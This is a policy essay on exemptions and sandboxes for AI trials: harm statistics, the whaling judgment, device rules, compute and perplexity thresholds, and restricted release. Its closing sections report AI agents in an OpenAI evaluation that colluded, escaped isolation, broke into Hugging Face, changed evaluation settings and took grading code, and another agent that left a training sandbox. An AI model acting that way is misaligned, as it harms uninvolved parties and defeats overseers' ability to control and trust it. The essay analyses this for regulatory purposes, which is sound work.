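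| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The last two columns are calculated as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 250 cases, but it would occur about 1,000 times if the system went on to handle a million renewals.

Before the United States licensed the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in 1998, researchers had given it to about 10,000 infants and seen five cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction. Five cases were too few to establish that the vaccine was the cause. The manufacturer withdrew it in 1999 after doctors reported more cases, and later estimates put the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The companies that developed the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants and vaccinated about half of them, which is close to the 30,000 that the rule of three requires for a risk of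 that size.

The rule assumes that somebody notices every harm. If the clinics learn of only half the harms, the upper bound doubles, and 250 cases with no reported harm are consistent with a true rate as high as 2.4%. This is a serious problem for AI advice given to people at home, who may never tell anyone that the advice was wrong.

The cases must also be independent, but often they are not, because patients at one clinic may share a pharmacy or a badly formatted set of records. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r runs from 0 (cases in a group are no more alike than any others) to 1 (all cases in a group turn out the same way). If 1,250 renewals come from 25 clinics with 50 cases each, and r is 0.1, the trial provides only as much information as about 212 independent cases, and the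 upper bound rises from 0.24% to about 1.4%.

Finally, the patients and the product in the trial must resemble those after the trial. A regulator learns little about frail patients on eight medicines from a trial that admits only healthy adults under 50. If the company replaces the model halfway through, the earlier cases are evidence about a system no longer in use.

### A fleet of driverless cars

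Cars are a good test of these numbers because road deaths are rare per mile but common overall. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse.

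US law has long limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. If 2,500 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, as a busy taxi might, the fleet covers 125 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 1.5 deaths at the 2024 US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, or about 1.3 at the lower rate of about 1.06 for the first half of 2025.

A year without a death would prove little. At the 2024 rate, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 22% chance of going a year without killing anyone. After a year with no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the fleet's death rate at 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. One death would not prove much either, because a fleet half as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 53% chance of at least one. A regulator that treats a first year without deaths as proof of safety, or shuts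 the programme down after one fatal crash, may be reacting mostly to chance.

A cap on the number of cars also doesn't limit how many miles they drive. If private owners bought the 2,500 cars and drove each one 12,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover only 30 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths over that distance, on average.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were 20% safer than human drivers. For deaths, the answer was about 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 2,500 taxis 88 years. For injuries it was 161 million miles, or about 15 months, and for crashes reported to the police it was 65 million miles, or about six months. So a trial with a fleet of this size can show fairly quickly whether the cars crash less often, but not whether they kill fewer people.

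### Protecting people while learning enough

The rule of three quantifies the conflict between protecting people and learning whether a product is safe. To rule out a harm rate of p with 95% confidence, a trial needs about 3/p cases with no harms. But if p is the true harm rate, that many cases will produce three harms on average. So a regulator that wants 95% confidence must be prepared for about three people to come to harm if the product is as bad as it fears. At 80% confidence, the expected number of harms is about 1.6. Changing the size of the trial does not help, because a smaller trial can rule out only higher harm rates.

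Whether three harms are acceptable depends mostly on how bad they are. Useful research can justify three people each losing $500 in an election market, but no ethics committee would knowingly approve three deaths from an AI doctor. A trial should be judged, though, by the harm it adds. If the fleet of cars kills two people during a trial but replaces human drivers who would also have killed two, the public is no worse off overall, even though the victims may be different people.

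One way around the conflict is to collect cases without exposing patients to the system's decisions. The prescription system could run in the background for a year while doctors made all the decisions, which might give researchers 30,000 cases in which to compare its choices with the doctors'. The comparison would find mistakes in the system's choices but would miss problems that arise only when people rely on it, such as a patient skipping a check-up because the renewal came through automatically. Some exposure is therefore still necessary, but the trial can start from a much better estimate of p.

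Phase gates reduce the harm from bad products by letting a trial grow or move to lighter supervision only after it has reached stated results. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals uses phases of this kind. A system that harms 2% of patients would harm about five people in a first phase of 250 cases, and would have less than a 1% chance of harming nobody. If the trial instead began with 30,000 cases and the regulator waited for the results, the system would harm about 600 people. Only systems with a low harm rate are likely to reach the large phases. But a harm that affects one patient in 5,000 will almost always not appear in the first phase, so a company should not present a first phase without harm as proof of safety.

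A regulator should also decide in advance which results will end or pause the trial. Without such a stopping rule, the company will be tempted to explain away each injury. Suppose the clinics plan 1,250 renewals, would accept a serious harm rate of one in 1,000, and want to detect a rate of one in 200. They could agree to stop at the fourth serious harm. This rule would mistakenly stop about 4% of trials at the acceptable rate, and it would stop about 87% at the higher rate. Stopping at the second harm would catch nearly every system with the higher rate, but it would also end more than a third of the trials of acceptable systems.

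Stopping a trial only after a set number of incidents works poorly for the worst harms. If the software may have caused even one death, the trial should pause until someone has found out what happened. If the potential harm is a catastrophe, even stopping after the first case would be too late.

Near-misses are mistakes that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught or a car that braked just in time. They are useful in small trials because they are more common than harms. Suppose a system harms one patient in 1,000 but has 20 near-misses for every harm. A trial with 250 patients has a 22% chance of including at least one harm, but over a 99% chance of including at least one near-miss. The regulator could therefore learn a lot from a small trial, as long as it requires companies to record their near-misses and does not punish them for honest reports.

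The weakness of relying on near-misses is that their ratio to harms may be different for AI. Human drivers who have many small crashes probably also have serious ones more often. An AI driver might hardly ever scrape a parked car but fail to recognise a person lying in the road. So while frequent near-misses are good evidence that a product is dangerous, having few of them is weaker evidence that it is safe.

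Drug trials combine most of these methods. In the United States, a phase 1 trial usually gives a new drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. In phase 2, researchers give it to up to several hundred patients to look for side effects and signs that it works. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. An independent committee often watches the results and can recommend stopping the trial early. If 3,000 people take the drug in phase 3 and none are harmed, the harm rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, so regulators continue to collect reports of harm after approval.

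Most AI trials could include a comparison group at little cost. The rule of three doesn't account for the harm patients also suffer under human doctors, and three injuries in 1,250 cases mean little until the regulator knows how many there would have been without the software. If the clinics randomly assigned patients to the AI system or a doctor, the difference between the groups would directly estimate the extra harm.

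AI trials cannot copy drug trials exactly, because a drug keeps the same formula throughout its trials, while a company may update an AI model every few weeks. If every small change restarted the count, no trial would ever reach 30,000 cases, but if no change did, a company could pass the early phases with a cautious model and then swap in a riskier one. The trial agreement should therefore state which changes restart the count. A new underlying model should normally send the trial back to an earlier phase, but correcting the wording of a reminder email should not.

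## Requiring a research purpose and testing for it

Suppose a company wants to sell AI legal advice to tenants facing eviction, in a state where only lawyers may give such advice. It asks for an exemption and says it is researching whether AI can help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Some tenants could lose their homes because of bad advice. A regulator might still accept that risk, because a good trial would show whether the advice works, and many later tenants would benefit. If the company only sold advice and published nothing, its customers would face the same risk just so that the company could make a profit.

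A research-purpose requirement also keeps out ordinary business. An exemption is worth money to any company the rule restricts, so without this requirement much of the industry might apply. The Swiss deposit sandbox has no research condition, and companies have used it simply to raise capital.

But a stated research purpose is weak evidence, because any applicant can write one down. It is also rarely entirely false, since almost every business learns something from its customers, and academics can use data from a business that would have run anyway, as they did with PredictIt's. A regulator therefore has to look at how the applicant has designed the trial. The best example of a court doing this is a dispute about whales.

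### Whaling in the Antarctic

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946 lets its members set common limits on whaling. Under an exception in Article VIII, any government may permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and that government decides how many.

In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which bound Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. In 2005, before the commission's scientists had finished reviewing JARPA, Japan replaced it with JARPA II, which doubled the planned catch of minke whales and added two larger species.

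Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise. The evidence about motive included a 2012 statement by the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who told a parliamentary committee that the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

In its March 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice first considered whether the whaling programme JARPA II involved scientific research. It found that broadly it did, because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. The court then considered whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. It based its answer on whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, not on motive.

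The court declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and a defined question, but the court thought they described good research rather than the meaning of the treaty. It also did not judge whether Japan's objectives were worthwhile or its methods the best available.

The court also accepted that officials may have several motives and that Japan could sell the meat, since the treaty provides for processing the whales. But Japan could not kill more whales than the research justified, whether to fund the research or to serve some other aim. The same principle would suit a trial of an AI product. The company could earn money from the trial but could not make it bigger to raise money.

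### How Japan chose the number of whales

| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year pilot with a lower target | 18 in seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after the same pilot | 0 |

Japan's researchers listed what they wanted to measure, such as the share of mature females that were pregnant, then used a standard formula to calculate how many whales they needed to detect a change. The result depended heavily on the inputs. If 90% of females were pregnant at the start, detecting a decline at a rate of 1.5% took 663 whales a year over six years (3,978 in total) but only 87 a year over 12 years (1,044 in total). Over six years, detecting a 1% rate took 1,617 whales a year, while a 2% rate took 348.

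Neither side disputed the formula, but the research plan rarely explained the inputs, and the unexplained choices kept producing a total of about 850. Japan used a six-year period for minke whales but 12 years for the other two species, although a main aim was to study how all three compete for food. It gave the court inconsistent reasons for choosing six years. Japan's own expert witness, Lars Walløe, called the six-year period arbitrary and thought funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he did not object to that influence.

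The researchers calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each larger species a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, but they planned to kill only 50. The court thought all this supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had chosen the total for minke whales first and the inputs afterwards.

The court accepted that some data, such as stomach contents, could come only from dead whales. But it found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using more biopsies, satellite tags and sightings. A 2007 paper that Japan cited in its defence called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research.

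### Missed targets, no end date and few results

After the first season, the fleet never reached its target for minke whales. Japan blamed the shortfall on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire aboard its main ship. That ship also could not haul in the larger fin whales, and Japan spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair. The court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches.

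The court was more troubled that Japan never changed the plan. A study of competition between three whale species continued for years even though almost all the whales killed were from one species. Japan also argued that the smaller catches could still produce useful results, given more time or less precision. This hurt its case because it suggested that the programme had never needed 850 whales a year.

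JARPA II had no end date, only a review after each six-year phase. By the time of the judgment, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme and cited only two peer-reviewed papers from it. The papers used data from nine whales in total and did not address the programme's objectives. The court also found little evidence of co-operation with other researchers.

The judges decided by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, based on all the facts together rather than any single one. They ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

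### The dissenting judges

Owada (2014), in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, argued that a court must presume a government's good faith unless there is conclusive evidence against it. He also thought that judges are not qualified to say what counts as science. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), he concluded that Japan's JARPA II whaling programme might be far from perfect, but any defects would not make it commercial whaling. Owada is Japanese, but the other three dissenting judges are not. Ronny Abraham objected that doubts about a programme's design are not enough to show that it has a purpose other than research. Mohamed Bennouna argued that JARPA II could not be commercial whaling because Japan did not run it for profit.

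Owada was right that bad design does not prove bad faith, since sincere but careless scientists might have written the same plan. But a regulator deciding on an exemption doesn't need to know whether the applicant is sincere, because a trial that cannot answer its research question does not justify its risks.

Yusuf (2014), in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, wanted to leave the review of research plans to the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. The committee knew more about whales than the judges did, but it could only comment on permits and generally adopted no position when its members disagreed, so leaving the question to it would in practice have left it to Japan. In 2005, 63 of the committee's participants refused to take part in reviewing the plan for JARPA II because the review of JARPA was unfinished.

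The dissenters' argument about the burden of proof is stronger for a sovereign state in court than for a company seeking an exemption. The company chose to apply and knows its own plan best, so it should have to show the trial is sound.

### What Japan did next

Japan designed its next Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A, around the judgment. The Fisheries Agency of Japan answered the court's criticisms one by one in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice*. The new programme would last 12 years, with a review after six. It included an explanation of the sample size, an assessment of non-lethal methods, a backup plan in case of disruption, and a database for other scientists. The planned catch fell to 333 minke whales a year.

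An expert panel of the whaling commission found that Japan's proposal contained too little information for a full review, according to The Conversation's *Killing whales for science*. Japan went ahead anyway. Figures from the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the programme, show that it caught 333 whales in each of the four seasons from 2015–16 to 2018–19.

Japan then left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next month, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan. NEWREP-A ended about eight years early, and a sister programme in the North Pacific, also planned for 12 years, stopped after two. This suggests Japan cared more about whaling than about finishing the research, although leaving the convention also ended its right to issue permits under Article VIII.

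The judgment reduced the planned catch by about 60%, to 333 whales, but that was still more than three times what the fleet had caught in 2012–13. Japan had also learned which features a research plan needed. Applicants for AI exemptions will learn this too, so a regulator has to check a plan's reasoning as well as its headings.

The court's test also has a gap because it leaves states free to choose their own objectives, as a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, notes. An ambitious enough objective can justify a very large sample. The court had a good reason not to rule on which research is worthwhile, but a regulator can refuse a trial because its research question is not worth the risk.

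### Questions for an AI trial

A regulator could turn the court's factors into questions for any applicant. The last column shows how the company with the legal-advice system might answer.

| Question | Problem in the whaling case | A good answer for the legal-advice trial |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a written question that the trial can answer? | Broad aims, such as monitoring an ecosystem | "Do tenants who use the system keep their homes as often as tenants with a legal-aid lawyer?" |
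| Did the applicant fix the protocol in advance? | Reasons for key choices were missing or changed later | The company registers its main outcome and method of analysis before the first tenant joins |
| Could a safer method answer the question? | No study of killing fewer whales | Lawyers have already tested the system on closed cases |
| Is the sample no larger than needed? | Unexplained inputs kept producing about 850 | The company explains every input and shows the smaller alternatives |
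| Is there an end date? | None | Recruitment stops after 12 months |
| Can outsiders use the data? | Few papers and little co-operation | University researchers receive anonymised results for every tenant |
| Is someone independent of the revenue? | Funding influenced the sample size | An outside evaluator analyses the results and reports directly to the regulator |

The last two answers go further than the court, which refused to make peer review a condition of scientific research and accepted that meat sales could fund the work. A regulator has reason to be stricter, because an AI company usually holds all the data from its trial and profits from a favourable result.

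Fixing the protocol in advance prevents the company from picking out favorable results afterwards. Suppose the system has no effect, but the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes and tests each at the usual 5% level. It then has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that looks real, and without a fixed protocol it could publish only that outcome.

The sample size needs the closest scrutiny. Suppose 60% of tenants with a legal-aid lawyer keep their homes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% among those who use the AI system, the company needs about 385 tenants in each group, and to detect a fall to 55% it needs about 1,530. A company that wants a bigger trial can therefore ask to detect a smaller difference, much as Japan's researchers could have reached almost any number of whales by changing the inputs. The smaller difference might well be worth detecting, since five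 extra evictions per 100 tenants is a serious harm, but neither calculation would justify a trial with 50,000 paying customers.

A trial does not need to meet every condition. The Iowa election market has no end date and has run under the same letter since 1993, but its stakes are tiny and its organisers took no pay. The written question is the only condition a regulator should never drop, because without it nobody can say how many users are enough or when the trial has finished.

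### Rules for experimental medical devices

American regulators keep business out of research in a different way. An investigational device exemption lets a company try an unapproved medical device on patients. An ethics committee must approve the study, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also approve the study if the device poses a significant risk. Researchers must normally obtain each patient's informed consent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* also requires monitoring, records and reports, even for studies of lower-risk devices.

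The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of promotion and other practices* sets the commercial limits. The company may not promote or test-market the device, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, prolong the study unduly, or describe the device as safe or effective for the use under study. If the data show that a high-risk device cannot win approval, the company must end the study promptly. FDA's *Investigators' Responsibilities for Significant Risk Device Investigations* (1995) explains that researchers must return or dispose of leftover devices when a study ends. The equivalent for an AI system would be to switch off users' access.

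The company plainly hopes to sell the device one day, but these rules make the study a poor way of doing business in the meantime, so nobody has to decide whether its interest in science is genuine. The rules are also easier to enforce than the whaling test, because it is much easier for an inspector to prove that a company advertised than that its sample was unreasonably large.

Two of the rules would need changes for AI. The ban on test marketing would exclude many firms in the British financial sandbox, which joined partly to find out whether anyone wanted their product. The limit on prices would barely restrict AI companies, because they could count research and development as a cost. A company that had spent $50 million developing a model could charge each of 1,000 users $50,000 without exceeding its costs. For AI, the price limit should let companies count only the cost of running the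 system and the study.

### Universities and New York's RAISE Act

Lawmakers can also base an exemption on who is doing the research, which avoids having to examine the research itself. New York's RAISE Act sets safety and transparency duties for developers of the most powerful AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the version signed in December 2025 exempted academic institutions, as long as they did not later assign their research to another party. As amended in 2026, the Act exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's similar law has no such exemption.

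According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the exemption covers universities only to the extent that they are engaged in academic research. A university that sold a chatbot to the public presumably could not rely on it for that business. The EU's AI Act instead exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

An official can check a university's accreditation in minutes, so this is the easiest test to apply. It is also the least informative, because a university can run a less careful trial than a company. The condition about assigning research dealt with the obvious workaround of a company having a university develop a model and then taking it over. But the exemption doesn't limit how powerful the model may be or how many people may use it. Hardly any university could afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the Act's main threshold. However,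 the Act also covers models made by distillation, which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A university could more plausibly produce a covered model this way because distillation is much cheaper.

### Letting companies in

The main objection to strict research tests is that they exclude companies, which hold most of the relevant AI systems and data. University researchers usually cannot inspect or alter a commercial model, and a trial of a weaker substitute may reveal little about the product people will use. If every regulator required unpaid professors, as in Iowa, few useful AI trials would happen.

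But a strict test doesn't have to ban payment. The whaling court allowed Japan to sell the meat, and device companies can recover their costs from patients. A regulator could let the legal-advice company charge tenants too, as long as the exemption makes the research duties binding. If the research needs 1,530 users and the company needs 10,000 to make a profit, the cap should be 1,530. The company would have to publish the results even if they were bad, and it would lose the exemption if it withheld data from the evaluator. The evaluator should receive a fixed fee, preferably through the regulator, so that it earns nothing extra for a favourable report.

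These duties would cost money, and a small company might need a grant to pay for the evaluation. Companies will also worry about trade secrets, though outside researchers mostly need to know what happened to the tenants, not how the model works. Some companies will still refuse these duties. A regulator may want to let them test whether their product sells, but it should call that a business trial and accept much less risk to users, because the public may learn nothing from it.

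## Limits on frontier AI models: capability, restricted access and internal testing

Capping the number of users limits risk well when each user adds a little of it. A cap is much less effective for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), because one criminal using a model that can break into hospital computers may be enough to cause a disaster.

Companies and governments have therefore tried other limits. A capability cap restricts how powerful a model may be, while restricted release controls who may use it. Companies also keep some models in-house, so those models have no outside users. This did not prevent harm in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems.

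### Counting training compute

Lawmakers need a measure that developers can apply before a model exists, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For a typical language model, this is roughly 6 × P × T, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

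The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which its provider must then assess and reduce. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can classify models below the threshold as systemic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have passed. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so Llama 3.1 would be above the European threshold but below theirs.

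These thresholds work like a scale-capped exemption because they exempt developers from the extra duties as long as their models stay small, but don't forbid larger models.

Compute is easy to count because a company knows its compute budget before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity bills. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations.

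But compute is only loosely related to capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that had advanced the frontier. Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall below the threshold that California and New York set to identify them. California's law may still cover them, because McCandlish was describing single training runs, while the law also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other major changes.

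A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Lowering the threshold would cover that model, but also many harmless ones. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵. He expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

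A threshold based on compute alone can burden start-ups, since cheaper chips bring large training runs within their reach. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a good guide to which developers can afford the paperwork, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

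OpenAI has proposed measuring the models themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

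log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss because developers try to reduce it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for results such as correct answers and working code.

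OpenAI published the perplexity scores of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubted this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but noted that OpenAI had used only a small amount of test data.

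Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" as models went from 0.70 to 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). That would have taken about 11 months at the earlier pace but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to test for abilities that nobody has predicted.

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

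*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. The proposal does not restrain anyone until the labs settle those points.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed it and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly that it ignores reinforcement learning. The scores below, which combine many tests of ability, come from Kaplan's article as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

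| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have blocked GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz also noticed that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to train models with a loss more than slightly below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress in those years.

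It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress now. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs followed the same pattern, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

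If a limit covered only pretraining, the labs would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage because it can teach a model to behave in ways its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments helped cause some recent incidents.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a lab could make its score worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find. An auditor who read all the training code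 might still be unable to tell whether an unusual method was a trick or honest research.

Scores can be misleading even when labs report them honestly. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.53. An evaluator can fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the labs.

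They were more worried about what happens when a limit ends. Labs would keep discovering better training methods that they could not yet use. If one lab then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could be very fast. They still supported the proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time and the labs could improve a flawed standard later.

That is a good argument for a voluntary slowdown, but not for exemptions. If a low score exempted developers from safety duties, any error in the measure could leave a dangerous model without oversight. Perplexity would be safer as a trigger for extra testing, with developers keeping their existing safety duties even if their models don't cross the threshold.

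The extra testing should examine the finished model. Kaplan suggested tracking the model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly than compute or perplexity. But a developer can measure them only once the model exists, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

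### Restricted release

Restricted release means giving only selected users access to a model, before or instead of general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a few dozen organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. OpenAI also offered specialised cybersecurity models to defenders it had vetted. The purpose is to let defenders fix their systems before attackers have an equally good tool.

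Restricted access caps the number of users, but it relies more on who they are than on how many there are. A few dozen organisations can together employ hundreds of thousands of people, and anyone with access could misuse it or sell a password. Choosing the users also creates the same favouritism problem as in other sandboxes, since a small hospital may need protection as much as a bank but is less likely to be selected.

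CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attackers use cheap open models or illicitly resold access to AI models. This does not show that anyone has resold access to a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. That should be harder, because a lab can watch a few dozen customers much more closely than millions. Attackers' use of open models is a more basic problem, since restricting one model helps only until somebody else publishes a comparable one.

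The US government became involved in release decisions in 2026. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

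Government testers may well find dangers that a company has missed. But as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company therefore cannot know in advance what will satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason. By contrast, even a no-action letter states the conditions the agency's staff are relying on.

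Restricted release also does not limit a lab's own use of its models. Kaplan's charts included three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, and 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above the best public Claude. The most capable model in existence may therefore run for weeks or months without any outside users.

### The EU's exemptions for research and testing

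The EU's AI Act largely leaves this internal period unregulated. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

The exemption in Article 2(8) matters more to a commercial lab, which can rarely claim that research is a model's only purpose. It does not limit the size of the model, the number of agents or the length of the work. However, other EU laws still apply, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as the trials on real people that Article 60 regulates.

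The exemption makes sense for most software, which does no harm until someone uses it. A company also needs to be able to build a prototype and find out that it is dangerous without breaking the law. But an AI agent can act by itself on any computer it can reach, so an internal test is harmless to outsiders only if the agent cannot get out of the test environment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

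In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

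OpenAI had no customers in this test, so it would have met any user cap. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and had no chance to prepare. The relevant size was the number of agents, and neither a user cap nor the EU's exemption restricts that number.

The agents also damaged the research, because a lab cannot rely on the results of a test that the system being tested can alter. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five of them changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code from the company's research computers on 19 July.

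After the break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Constantin reported a second pause. By OpenAI's own account, an agent got out of a training sandbox (an isolated computer environment, not a regulatory programme) in September, and the company then stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time. OpenAI lost time during these pauses while its competitors carried on, which is a good reason for common rules on when a lab must stop.

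*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, did not cover the break-in, and that State Senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake. The break-in was probably excluded because the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

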